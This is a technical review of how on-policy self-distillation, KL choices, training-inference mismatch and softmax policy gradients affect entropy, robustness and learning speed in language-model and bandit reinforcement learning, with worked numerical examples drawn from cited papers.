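Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, explain how self-distillation can narrow a model's range of solutions even when every demonstration is correct. If solutions A and B are equally good and the model chooses A 70 per cent of the time, about 70 per cent of the demonstrations will show A. If seeing a demonstration triples the teacher's odds of choosing the solution shown, a student that minimises reverse KL will move to choosing A 78 per cent of the time.

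If the updated student becomes the new teacher each time, A's share rises to 87 and then 94 per cent over the next two rounds. If the original model remains the teacher and only the demonstrations come from the student, A's share levels off at about 83 per cent. Ideal reinforcement learning would leave the split at 70/30, since both solutions earn the same reward. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested self-distilled models on finding paths through graphs and answering science questions. The models matched or exceeded the average performance of reinforcement learning but produced much less varied answers.

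Zucchet and Linderman studied this loop by training Olmo 3 7B Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Their default loss lay halfway between forward and reverse KL. The teacher was a running average of the student, and its parameters moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's after each update. Entropy stayed fairly stable with these settings. It collapsed when they switched to pure reverse KL, and also when they kept the default loss but used the current student as the teacher. The slowly averaged teacher prevented collapse about as well as a fixed one, although it absorbs half of a change in the student in only about fourteen updates.

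Accuracy differed by only a few percentage points among the settings that avoided collapse. Each chemistry setting had a single run of 150 updates, but the pattern reappeared in three runs per setting with Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems. In those runs, the settings that lowered entropy most also needed the smallest updates. Reverse KL made the student worse than before training at a learning rate of 0.00001, while losses closer to forward KL still improved the student at 0.00003.

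To save computation, training software often compares student and teacher only on the student's most likely tokens. How it handled the remaining tokens also affected entropy. When it combined them into a single category, entropy rose as it compared fewer tokens separately, but when it ignored them and rescaled the probabilities of the tokens it kept, entropy changed little.

Too much compensation causes the opposite problem, excess entropy. In a longer run on the school mathematics problems, pure forward KL finished with entropy far above its starting level, while every mixture with some reverse KL finished below it. *E²-OPSD* (2026) attempts to control this kind of overshoot in self-distillation.

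### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that a teacher, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1 nat at 18.5 per cent of the tokens it generated on competition mathematics problems. A smaller student trained on its own text with reverse KL reached that level at only 6.8 per cent of tokens. Reverse KL tends to give better average accuracy and forward KL preserves more alternatives, so the paper's method uses both.

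Their method trains the student with reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is high:

loss = reverse KL + α · forward KL, if the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8

loss = reverse KL, otherwise

The weight α is 1 in the main experiments. To save memory, the forward part uses only the teacher's sixteen most likely tokens. The extra calculation lengthens each training step by about 4.5 per cent.

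Jin, Min and colleagues compared this method with ordinary on-policy distillation on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each question. They reported average accuracy and pass@8, the share of questions that received at least one correct answer. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Student | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1.16 | 1.37 |
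| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.80 | 5.05 |

The larger gains in pass@8 are consistent with the students having kept more alternatives. However, some of the benchmarks are very small. For the largest student, solving three more questions on each of AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 accounts for more than half of the average pass@8 gain.

The position of the extra entropy seems to matter as well as the amount. Jin, Min and colleagues also trained a student with reverse KL and a general reward for entropy. Its average entropy was similar to that of the student trained with their method, but its average accuracy on MATH500 was 66.9 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent for their method. It also matched the teacher less closely at the tokens where the teacher was uncertain. Applying forward KL to a random fifth of tokens gave an accuracy of 67.3 per cent, and applying it to all tokens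 gave 67.6 per cent.

The method did less well in an outside test by Li, Shen and colleagues, who compared it with plain reverse KL on five instruction-following benchmarks, using three teacher–student pairs. Compared with reverse KL, it raised the average score from 18.1 to 20.0 for a small GPT-2 student, but lowered it from 24.0 to 21.2 for TinyLlama and from 28.4 to 26.3 for Qwen3-0.6B. Their own method, which had the highest average score for all three students, usually sharpens the teacher's probability distribution. For a teacher with 1 nat of entropy and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it raises the teacher's probabilities to about the tenth power before rescaling them. The benchmarks scored how closely each response's wording matched a reference answer, so the students had less to gain from keeping alternative answers available than they would in a test that allows eight attempts.

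The rule also doesn't protect the student from a teacher that is wrongly certain, because it adds forward KL only where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats. Even an equal split between two tokens falls below that threshold, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Where the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.999, forward KL would do little to preserve the alternatives anyway, because a student that matches the teacher also gives that token 0.999.

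## In what sense is a peaked policy brittle to small changes in its logits?

A student that matches a 0.999/0.001 teacher has a gap of about 6.9 between its logits, so adding a small amount to either logit barely changes the student's probabilities. A peaked policy can still be brittle if the ratio between old and new probabilities matters, or if a disturbance reaches the network's scores before a later step magnifies them.

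### Adding a small amount to a logit

The derivative of the softmax gives the rate at which an action's probability changes with its own logit:

∂π(a)/∂θ(a) = π(a) · [1 − π(a)]

With two actions, this derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either action. It describes only very small changes, but larger changes follow the same pattern. The table shows the exact effect of adding 1 to the second action's logit.

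| Policy | p(1 − p) | Second action's new probability | Increase | New probability ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 | 0.250 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 1.46 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 0.090 | 0.232 | 0.132 | 2.32 |
| 0.999/0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 2.71 |

A small change in the logits moves the peaked policy least. The second logit would have to rise by 6.9 to make its two actions equally likely, compared with 2.2 for the 0.9/0.1 policy. The drawback of this stability is that the same small factor weakens the learning signal from reward. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the effect as a defence by training a student to widen the difference between the probability of the teacher's action and those of the others. As long as that difference stays positive under every allowed disturbance of the input, the student's preferred action cannot change.

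Relative changes, by contrast, are largest for rare actions. The derivative of an action's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π(a), which is close to 1 for a rare action and close to 0 for a likely one. Adding 1 to the logit of a very rare action therefore multiplies its probability by almost e, or 2.72. In the peaked policy, this raises the chance of trying the second action at least once in sixteen attempts from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent.

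This matters for any method that uses probability ratios or log-probabilities, including penalties for diverging from a confident teacher. Suppose a training method caps the rise in an action's probability at 20 per cent per batch. The rare action reaches that limit when its logit rises by 0.18. The likely action never reaches it, because its probability can rise by only 0.1 per cent.

The sensitivity comes from the action being rare, however the remaining probability is distributed. An action with a probability of 0.001 responds the same way whether the other 0.999 belongs to one action or is spread over a thousand.

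### When the peak comes from scaling

A policy can also be peaked because a low temperature magnifies small differences between its scores. Suppose a network's raw scores for two actions differ by 0.1, and a disturbance lowers the higher score and raises the lower one by 0.1 each. The difference shifts by 0.2 and changes sign, so the policy now favors the other action.

| Temperature | Favoured action before | Same action after |
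|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the disturbance reverses an almost certain choice. If it were added after the division by temperature, it would lower the favoured action's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.99994.

Raw scores that are 10 apart at a temperature of 1 give the same 0.99995, but a disturbance of 0.2 in those scores has almost no effect. The brittleness of a peaked policy therefore depends on how the raw difference compares with the disturbances it is likely to meet, which the probabilities alone do not show. A network can produce the same scaling at a fixed temperature by enlarging the weights of its last layer, which amplifies errors from earlier layers along with the logit gap.

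Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, prove a general limit for softmax policies with finitely many actions:

change in policy ≤ (largest change in any raw score) / (2τ)

Here τ is the temperature. The change in policy is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which for two actions equals the absolute change in either probability. In the example, each raw score changes by 0.1, so the limit at a temperature of 1 is 0.05, and the actual change is just below that. At a temperature of 0.01 the limit is 5, which is uninformative because no policy can change by more than 1.

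The bound treats the sensitivity of the raw scores as fixed while the temperature varies. It is also a worst case, which a policy approaches only when its actions are almost equally likely. For the scores in the example, the policy is less sensitive to a tiny disturbance at a temperature of 0.01, where the probability changes at a rate of 0.0045 per unit of raw difference, than at a temperature of 1, where the rate is 0.25. At an exact tie, however, the rate at the lower temperature is 25. Scaling therefore produces a policy that hardly reacts in most states but is very sensitive where two scores are nearly equal.

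Chakraborty and colleagues study groups of interacting agents, where such a reaction can spread. In one of their examples, the second agent's next state copies the first agent's action. A disturbance passes almost fully to the second agent if the first agent's policy switches sharply with its own state, and hardly at all if that policy barely reacts to its state.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, derives a similar bound for changes in the reward:

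change in policy ≤ (largest change in reward) / (2α(1 − γ))

Here α is the weight of an entropy bonus, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The proof has two main steps. First, a change in reward can change an action's long-run value by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much. Second, the softmax turns that change in value into a change in probability.

Suppose two answers to a question are equally good, and a developer adds 0.001 to the reward for one of them. Without an entropy bonus, the only optimal policy gives that answer every time. With an entropy bonus of weight α = 0.01, the best policy gives it with probability 0.525, and with α = 0.0001, the probability is 0.99995. Xu argues that such near-ties are common in language models, since many lines of reasoning can earn the same reward.

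This result compares the fully optimised policies for two rewards. It applies to retraining and assumes the weights used to combine several rewards stay fixed. It does not cover a policy that stopped short of the optimum or copied its peak from a teacher.

### How a student acquires sharp switches

A student that copies a teacher widens its logit gap until it matches the teacher's. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed response gives the chosen token a target probability of 1, which no finite gap can produce, so continued training can keep widening the gap.

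Large logit gaps matter when the teacher prefers opposite actions in two states that look similar. A student copying the 0.999/0.001 teacher must change its gap by 13.8 between the two states, compared with 4.4 for the 0.9/0.1 teacher. The table shows the probability of the first action if the gap changes linearly between them.

| Position between the two states | Student of the 0.999/0.001 teacher | Student of the 0.9/0.1 teacher |
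|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| One tenth of the way | 0.996 | 0.853 |
| Halfway | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Six tenths of the way | 0.201 | 0.392 |
| Second state | 0.001 | 0.100 |

The student of the more confident teacher changes its behaviour more slowly near either state, but about three times as fast around the midpoint between them. How much this matters depends on how often the student meets inputs close to a point where its preferred action switches. If the teacher prefers the same action in both states, the student has no such switch to copy.

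The calculation assumes that the student can tell the two states apart, which it cannot do in TigerDoor. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) considers students that often cannot, and proposes adding random noise to the teacher's movements during training so that it learns smoother behaviour. In simulated walking tasks with a noise level of 0.2, the student predicted the actions of a teacher trained at that level less accurately than those of some teachers trained with more noise. The added noise changed how the teacher moved through the task, so the result is more about how smoothly the teacher's behaviour varies between states than about how certain it is in each one.

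### Different probabilities from the same model

Small changes to the logits are routine in language-model training. One program, the inference engine, generates the responses, and another, the training engine, computes the updates. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their additions differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Because of this difference, called training-inference mismatch, the training engine updates a slightly different policy from the one that generated the responses.

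Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that if no logit differs by more than a small amount ε between the two engines, a token's log-probability differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.999 and 0.2 for a token with probability 0.001. A difference of 0.2 means that one engine gives the token 1.22 times the probability that the other does.

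A peaked policy seldom samples its rare tokens, so its average mismatch is small. If the logit gap differs by 0.2 between the engines, the log-probability of a sampled action differs on average by 0.0004 for the 0.999/0.001 policy and by 0.1 for the 0.5/0.5 policy. Any harm must therefore come from the few occasions when the peaked policy samples a rare token.

The inference engine is more likely to choose a rare token when a numerical error has raised that token's probability, so errors on sampled rare tokens tend to inflate their probabilities rather than cancel. If a long response contains twenty such tokens, each 10 per cent too likely under the inference engine, their combined probability is too high by a factor of 6.7.

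Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the disturbance from the token's probability with an exact formula:

ratio = p + (1 − p) · e^d

The ratio is a token's probability under the training engine, p, divided by its probability under the inference engine. The displacement d is the training engine's log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], minus the inference engine's. If d is 2, the ratio is 7.4 when p is 0.001 and 1.006 when p is 0.999.

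They then compared the two engines' probabilities for about 12 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts.

| Token's probability in the training engine | Typical deviation of the log ratio |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.0064 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.00068 |
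| Above 0.999 | 0.00001 |

The displacement depended little on confidence. Its typical size varied by a factor of 1.8 across the full range of probabilities, while that of the log ratio varied by a factor of about 320,000. If the model had become confident mainly by magnifying small differences in its scores, the displacement should have grown with confidence, but it grew only slightly. However, all the tokens came from one model, so the measurement does not compare more and less confident models.

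Very large ratios also require very large disturbances, which were more common in the mixture-of-experts model. Its largest displacement was 19.4, compared with 2.1 in a conventional model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. One likely reason is that small numerical differences can change which experts a token passes through. The two engines routed tokens through exactly the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8 per cent of positions, and disturbances were larger where the routing differed more. Even where the routing matched, the logit differences were about three times as spread out as in the conventional model.

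### Mismatch can make training collapse

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests the effect of mismatch by removing it. Its inference engine, VeXact, produces exactly the same probabilities as the training engine. In one experiment, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematics with either VeXact or a standard inference engine. Both setups used a simple method that makes one update per batch.

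With the standard engine, the model improved at first, then declined after update 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same measures reached 0.753 and 0.534. Only the engine differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that mismatch can cause a collapse.

In a separate test on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens in the wrong direction with the standard engine, compared with none with VeXact. These tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage, or more likely despite a negative one.

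The paper also traces a single sentence through both engines. They agreed closely on most words, but after "The problem states" the inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability, only about 0.56, to a colon and a new line. The reversal therefore happened where more than one continuation was plausible, which is where the softmax is most sensitive, rather than where the distribution was peaked.

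Rounding causes only part of the mismatch in practice, because many systems also let the inference engine keep using old parameters while training continues. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two causes separately by training Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 updates. Accuracy was 46.5 per cent when the inference engine stayed closely matched to the trainer, 26.4 per cent when it used coarse 8-bit numbers, and 0.2 per cent when it kept the original parameters throughout.

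The rounding error stayed about the same size during training, and removing its average effect at each position restored the full 46.5 per cent. The error from old parameters grew, because each biased update increased the difference that biased the next one. A collapse that steadily worsens may therefore be due more to old parameters than to how peaked the policy is.

Developers can also correct for mismatch by weighting each token by its probability ratio, usually with an upper limit. Yu and colleagues set a stricter limit for confident tokens, in line with their formula. This raised their Qwen1.5 model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 31.0 to 34.8 per cent. A single limit of 1.13 for all tokens affected a similar share of tokens but reduced the score to 8.9 per cent. It mainly affected uncertain tokens, and so apparently removed much of what the model needed to learn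 from.

Li, Xu and colleagues instead exclude the rarest tokens from both sampling and training. Their threshold is about two millionths of the most likely token's probability, so the second action in a 0.999/0.001 policy would be well above it.

### Is the teacher's confidence to blame?

No published experiment appears to vary only a teacher's confidence and measure how strongly its student reacts to small changes in the logits. The student's wide logit gaps and sharp switches are derived mathematically, and the switches also depend on how its network behaves between the states it has learned. Researchers have measured the larger mismatch on uncertain tokens and the collapses that mismatch can cause, but they have not traced either to a confident teacher.

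In the closest experiment, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) sharpened the teacher by lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.2 during on-policy distillation, while keeping the student's at 1. This multiplies the teacher's logit gaps, and any errors in them, by five, which is enough to turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.99998 and 0.00002. Training became unstable and the student's results on AIME 2024 worsened, which the paper attributes to a greater mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities. But the student, Qwen3-1.7B, was already difficult to train with the teacher's temperature at 1, improving at first and then declining. The experiment did not test how the trained student responded to disturbances.

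Copying a teacher can also make a policy steadier. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) reports that distillation after training improved robustness to disturbed inputs. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes such a test on Atari games, in which students kept to the same action under random input noise more often than their teacher did. The teacher had learned by temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate of future reward using later estimates. Lyle and colleagues argue that this method encourages abrupt changes between states. The students may have been steadier because they did not learn this way, so the result does not show how a more confident teacher would have affected them.

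Research on entropy bonuses gives some support to the link between low entropy and fragility. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that training for both reward and entropy protects a policy against a set of disturbances at least as large as its entropy. A policy with little entropy therefore gets a weaker guarantee, but this does not prove that it is fragile. The theorem also concerns changes to the environment rather than to the logits.

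Experiments with a simulated hopping robot in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) show a similar but uneven pattern. Under moderate disturbance, policies scored 0.31 with an entropy weight of 0.1, 0.67 with a weight of 0.4 and 0.54 with a weight of 0.5. The standard deviations were all above 0.3. The entropy weight also affects which movements a robot learns, so the higher scores may come more from safer movements than from flatter probabilities.

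For language models, the most suggestive evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. Their models collapsed more often during reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning than after on-policy distillation, which left them with more entropy. They mention training-inference mismatch as a possible source of instability, and their fine-tuned runs needed filters for mismatched responses and regular updates to the inference engine's parameters. But this comparison, like the smaller gains after fine-tuning, cannot show that low entropy was the cause.

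## Why does a policy that starts out peaked learn slowly?

A peaked policy rarely tries its less likely actions, so training seldom provides evidence that one of them is better. The policy gradient also barely changes the logit of a rare action, even when it is computed from the exact reward of every action. This does no harm if the favoured action is the best one, but if a student has copied a peak on the wrong action, correcting it can take hundreds or thousands of updates, and more still when another action is almost as good as the best.

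### Waiting for a rare action

The 0.999/0.001 policy takes its second action in only about 1.6 per cent of groups of sixteen attempts, so that action takes 63 groups on average to appear. If no other action earns a reward, GRPO learns nothing until then.

Larger groups help roughly in proportion to their size. With 64 attempts the chance rises to 6.2 per cent, and it takes 693 attempts to reach 50 per cent. The problem can be worse for a language model, because a correct response may need several unlikely tokens. A response that needs two such tokens, each with probability 0.001, appears about once in a million attempts.

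Even the first success changes the policy little. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 takes the second action and earns 1, while the other fifteen earn 0. The group average is 1/16, so the advantage is 15/16 for the success and −1/16 for each failure. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the second logit by 0.059 and lowers the first by the same amount, moving the second action's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0011. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would make this update about four times as large.

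### Why exact gradients are slow too

Even with an exact gradient, which doesn't require sampling an action first, the softmax rule multiplies the change in each logit by that action's probability. Suppose there are two actions, and only the second, which has probability p, earns a reward of 1. At a learning rate of 1, each update raises its logit by p(1 − p), whereas supervised training on the second action raises it by 1 − p. The table shows how many updates the second action needs to become the more likely one, with supervised training in the last column.

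| Starting probability of the better action | Chance of appearing in 16 attempts | First change in its logit | Exact policy-gradient updates needed | Supervised updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.090 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.0099 | 56 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.0010 | about 510 | 4 |

Reducing the correct action's starting probability from 0.1 to 0.001 makes reinforcement learning about 64 times slower, but only doubles the number of updates supervised learning needs. A few corrected examples can therefore remove a peak that would take hundreds of reinforcement learning updates to remove.

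Exact gradients do not make progress much faster on average than sampled ones. In the most peaked case, the sampled update is zero in 98 per cent of groups and usually about 0.059 in the rest, so the average over all groups is 0.0009. The exact update, which uses all the rewards, is 0.001 every time, so it mainly replaces rare jumps with small, steady steps.

A peak that a policy has learned from reward is just as slow to remove. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, start from a policy with two equally likely actions, make n updates in favour of one of them, and then reverse the rewards. They prove that the policy gradient needs at least n more updates to get back to the start. An update based on the supervised loss needs at most

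2 + (1/η) · log(1 + 2ηn)

which is fewer than ten updates when n is 1,000 and the learning rate η is 1. However, that update has to know which action is currently best, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes class it as unsuitable for learning from sampled actions.

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports that neither larger learning rates nor normalised gradients worked well as remedies for this slow learning, even in simple problems.

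### A second-best action can delay the best one

Mei and colleagues show a further difficulty in a bandit problem, a decision problem with a single state. Theirs has three actions, or arms, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They used exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.4, and compared two starting policies that each put 94 per cent of their probability on the worst arm. The table shows the first update for each policy.

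| | Arm 1 (reward 1.0) | Arm 2 (reward 0.9) | Arm 3 (reward 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good start** | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Advantage | 0.847 | 0.747 | −0.053 |
| Change in logit | +0.0169 | +0.0030 | −0.0199 |
| New probability | 0.0518 | 0.0102 | 0.9380 |
| **Bad start** | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Advantage | 0.851 | 0.751 | −0.049 |
| Change in logit | +0.0034 | +0.0150 | −0.0184 |
| New probability | 0.0102 | 0.0516 | 0.9382 |

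Arms 1 and 2 have similar advantages, so their starting probabilities largely determine which logit rises faster. From the bad start, arm 2's logit rises 4.4 times as fast as arm 1's. Arm 1, the best arm, becomes slightly more likely because probability shifts from arm 3 to both other arms, but its probability falls relative to arm 2's.

In a repeat of the calculation, the best arm's probability climbs to about 3 per cent over the first forty updates, then falls as the policy shifts towards arm 2, reaching a low of roughly 0.4 per cent after about 2,000 updates. Mei and colleagues found that the policy needed more than 7,000 updates to escape from the region around arm 2. From the good start, it was close to optimal after 100 updates.

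The two starting policies contain the same three probabilities in a different order, so they have the same entropy, 0.254 nats. Entropy alone therefore cannot predict how quickly a peaked policy will learn, because the speed also depends on which of the unlikely actions the teacher gave more probability.

The best arm, arm 1, loses probability because the remaining failures of arm 3 mostly raise arm 2. A little over a hundred updates from the bad start, the policy is near 0.01/0.97/0.02. The average reward is 0.885, so arm 1 has an advantage of 0.115 and arm 2 only 0.015. But arm 2 is 97 times as likely, so its logit rises almost 13 times as fast. Nearly all of that rise comes from updates where arm 3 does badly, which lower its logit and raise the others in proportion to their probabilities, so arm 2 gets almost all the benefit.

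Mei and colleagues prove that the best arm has passed its lowest probability once

π(1) / π(3) ≥ [r(2) − r(3)] / (2 · [r(1) − r(2)])

With these rewards, the best arm has to become four times as likely as the worst. If arm 2 earned 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best arm would need to be only 0.4 times as likely as the worst. A good second-best action is therefore a bigger obstacle than a mediocre one, although settling for it loses less reward.

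### Guarantees and worst cases

The exact policy gradient does eventually find the best arm from any starting policy. For a bandit with K arms and a uniform start, Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible reward after t updates is at most

5K² / t

For three arms this is 45/t, which guarantees a shortfall of no more than 0.01 after 4,500 updates. For other starting policies, the limit is 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best arm has had so far. If c is 0.001, the limit stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, for the first five million updates. Because these are upper limits, actual learning can be faster. In the two-action example, which also starts at 0.001, the better action took the lead after about 510 updates at a learning rate of 1.

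*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* gives a limit in the other direction. For any learning rate up to 1, some starting policies need at least

C / (Δ · π(a*))

updates to escape from a suboptimal action. Here π(a*) is the best arm's starting probability, Δ is its lead in reward over the next-best arm, and C is a positive constant. In simulations where all the other arms earned the same reward, the escape time grew in inverse proportion to π(a*) once that probability was small, as the formula suggests.

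With many states, even a uniform start may not help. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem in which the policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. The number of states is |S|, the discount factor is γ, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number of states appears with an exponent that itself grows exponentially as γ approaches 1, that is, as later rewards count for more.

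The result assumes exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and an equal chance of starting in each state. It also requires γ above 0.96, a learning rate below (1 − γ)²/5, and a number of states at least proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁶. No state has more than three actions. The result does not contradict the 5K²/t guarantee, which covers a single state.

The delay builds up along a chain of states. Ignoring constant factors, the number of updates each main state takes is at least the number for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the one two places after that at least about 5.6 million.

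Laroche and Tachet des Combes's result on reversing updates suggests why such chains are hard. The best action in one state can depend on what the policy does later, so the policy may first learn the wrong action in that state and then have to unlearn it. Li, Wei and colleagues designed their example to be hard, and it has no teacher, but it shows that a policy can learn slowly even when it starts without a peak.

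An entropy bonus allows convergence faster than a 1/t rate, but to a slightly different policy. The methods below change the softmax or the gradient instead.

### Replacing the softmax

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* proposes the escort transform, which turns scores into probabilities with a power instead of an exponential:

π(a) = |θ(a)|^k / Σ_b |θ(b)|^k

Here k is at least 1. The factor π(a) in the gradient becomes π(a)^(1 − 1/k), multiplied by a term that depends on the size of the scores. For k = 2, an action with probability 0.001 gets a factor of 0.032 instead of 0.001. For k = 1, the factor no longer depends on the action's probability.

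The guarantee also improves. For k = 2, the shortfall is at most 9√K/(ct), so the bound grows as 1/c rather than 1/c² when the probability c is low. With two arms and c = 0.001, this is about 13,000/t, compared with 5,000,000/t for the softmax. However, the new bound adds a factor of √K, which grows with the number of actions and is considerable for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

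In tests on random bandits with 10, 50 and 100 arms, the escort transform with k = 2 consistently found the best arm quickly, while the softmax was much slower. Mei and colleagues also trained a small neural network to move through four connected rooms, where the main goal gave a reward of 1.0 and four others gave 0.7. The softmax policy often got stuck at the lesser goals, while the escort policy soon reached the main one. Both comparisons used exact gradients, but the escort transform also learned faster with sampled gradients on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

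### Using noise and an optimistic baseline

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, keep the softmax but estimate the gradient differently. After sampling an action A with reward R, the usual estimator changes the logit of each action a by an amount proportional to

(R − b) · [1(a = A) − π(a)]

The baseline b estimates the average reward, and 1(a = A) is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. The alternate estimator leaves out the −π(a) term, so it changes only the sampled action's logit. The two estimators have the same average when the baseline is exact.

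The usual and alternate estimators behave very differently on a peaked policy. Suppose the 0.999/0.001 policy samples its first action, and noise makes the reward 0.5 higher than the baseline. At a learning rate of 1, the usual estimator changes each logit by only 0.0005, while the alternate estimator raises the first logit by 0.5. A later reward below the baseline lowers that logit again. Under the alternate estimator, the first logit therefore drifts at random and may fall far enough for the policy to start sampling the second action.

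An optimistic baseline flattens the policy more directly. If the baseline b is higher than the rewards the policy is getting, the alternate estimator keeps lowering the logit of whichever action it samples. A baseline that is too low makes the policy more peaked.

Garg and colleagues tested both effects on bandits with three arms. In one test, the arms had average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, with added noise, and the starting policy gave the best arm a probability of about 0.00005. Over 1,000 steps, the usual estimator and the exact gradient both failed to learn, while the alternate estimator found a good policy. Without the noise, none of the methods learned from the peaked start. In another test, with average rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a starting baseline of 4 helped the alternate estimator escape a peaked start, but a baseline of −4 made it perform worse than the usual one even from a uniform start.

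Researchers also tested peaks that developed during training. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and the researchers swapped the left and right controls halfway through training. With the settings that worked best in the first half, the policy trained with the alternate estimator recovered, but the one trained with the usual estimator did not. The baseline still reflected the earlier, better results, so it was optimistic after the swap, and the policy's entropy rose.

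These findings may not apply well to language models that learn from automatic checkers. A checker that always gives the same answer the same score adds no reward noise, and averaging over large batches reduces any remaining noise. GRPO's baseline is also the group's average reward, so it cannot be optimistic when every attempt in the group fails.

### Giving less weight to rare failures

Delightful Policy Gradient, or DG, targets the effect that holds back the best arm in the three-armed bandit. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse this method, which multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a weight:

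w(a) = σ(A(a) · [−log π(a)] / τ)

A(a) is the advantage, τ is a temperature, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A rare action gets a weight near 1 if its advantage is positive and near 0 if it is negative. As τ approaches zero, the method ignores every action with a negative advantage.

When arms 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, the ordinary gradient with a learning rate of 1 moves the difference between the first two logits by 0.0134 in arm 2's favour. The zero-temperature version moves it by 0.0017 in arm 1's favour. This version ignores arm 3's failures, which produced most of arm 2's gain under the ordinary gradient.

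Mei and Osband prove that, near a suboptimal arm j, the zero-temperature version needs a time of at most

4K / (Δ · ε) · log[π(j) / π(1)]

to make the best arm as likely as arm j or leave the region that the proof covers. Here ε is the total probability of all arms except j, and Δ is the difference in reward between arms 1 and j. They describe the bound as logarithmic in the ratio of the two starting probabilities, but ε is also small when a policy is peaked. The proof requires π(1) to be at least ε/K, so the bound is never less than 4/(Δ · π(1)) times the logarithm. It therefore still grows at least in inverse proportion to the best arm's starting probability.

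DG offers no such benefit when there are only two actions, because there is no third action whose failures could strengthen the wrong one. Its zero-temperature version then closes the gap between the logits at a rate of 2p(1 − p)², slightly slower than the ordinary gradient's 2p(1 − p). DG removes the extra delay caused by a second-best action, but learning about a rare action is still slow.

The proof also assumes that training can adjust each state's logits separately, which is not true of a neural network. Mei and Osband give a counterexample with two equally common states and one shared parameter, so an action has the same probability in both. The action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the alternative always earns 0. The ordinary gradient correctly reduces the action's probability to zero. The zero-temperature version ignores the large loss, so the probability settles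 at 1/11, for an average reward of about −4.1. With a temperature of 1, DG settles at a probability of about 0.116.

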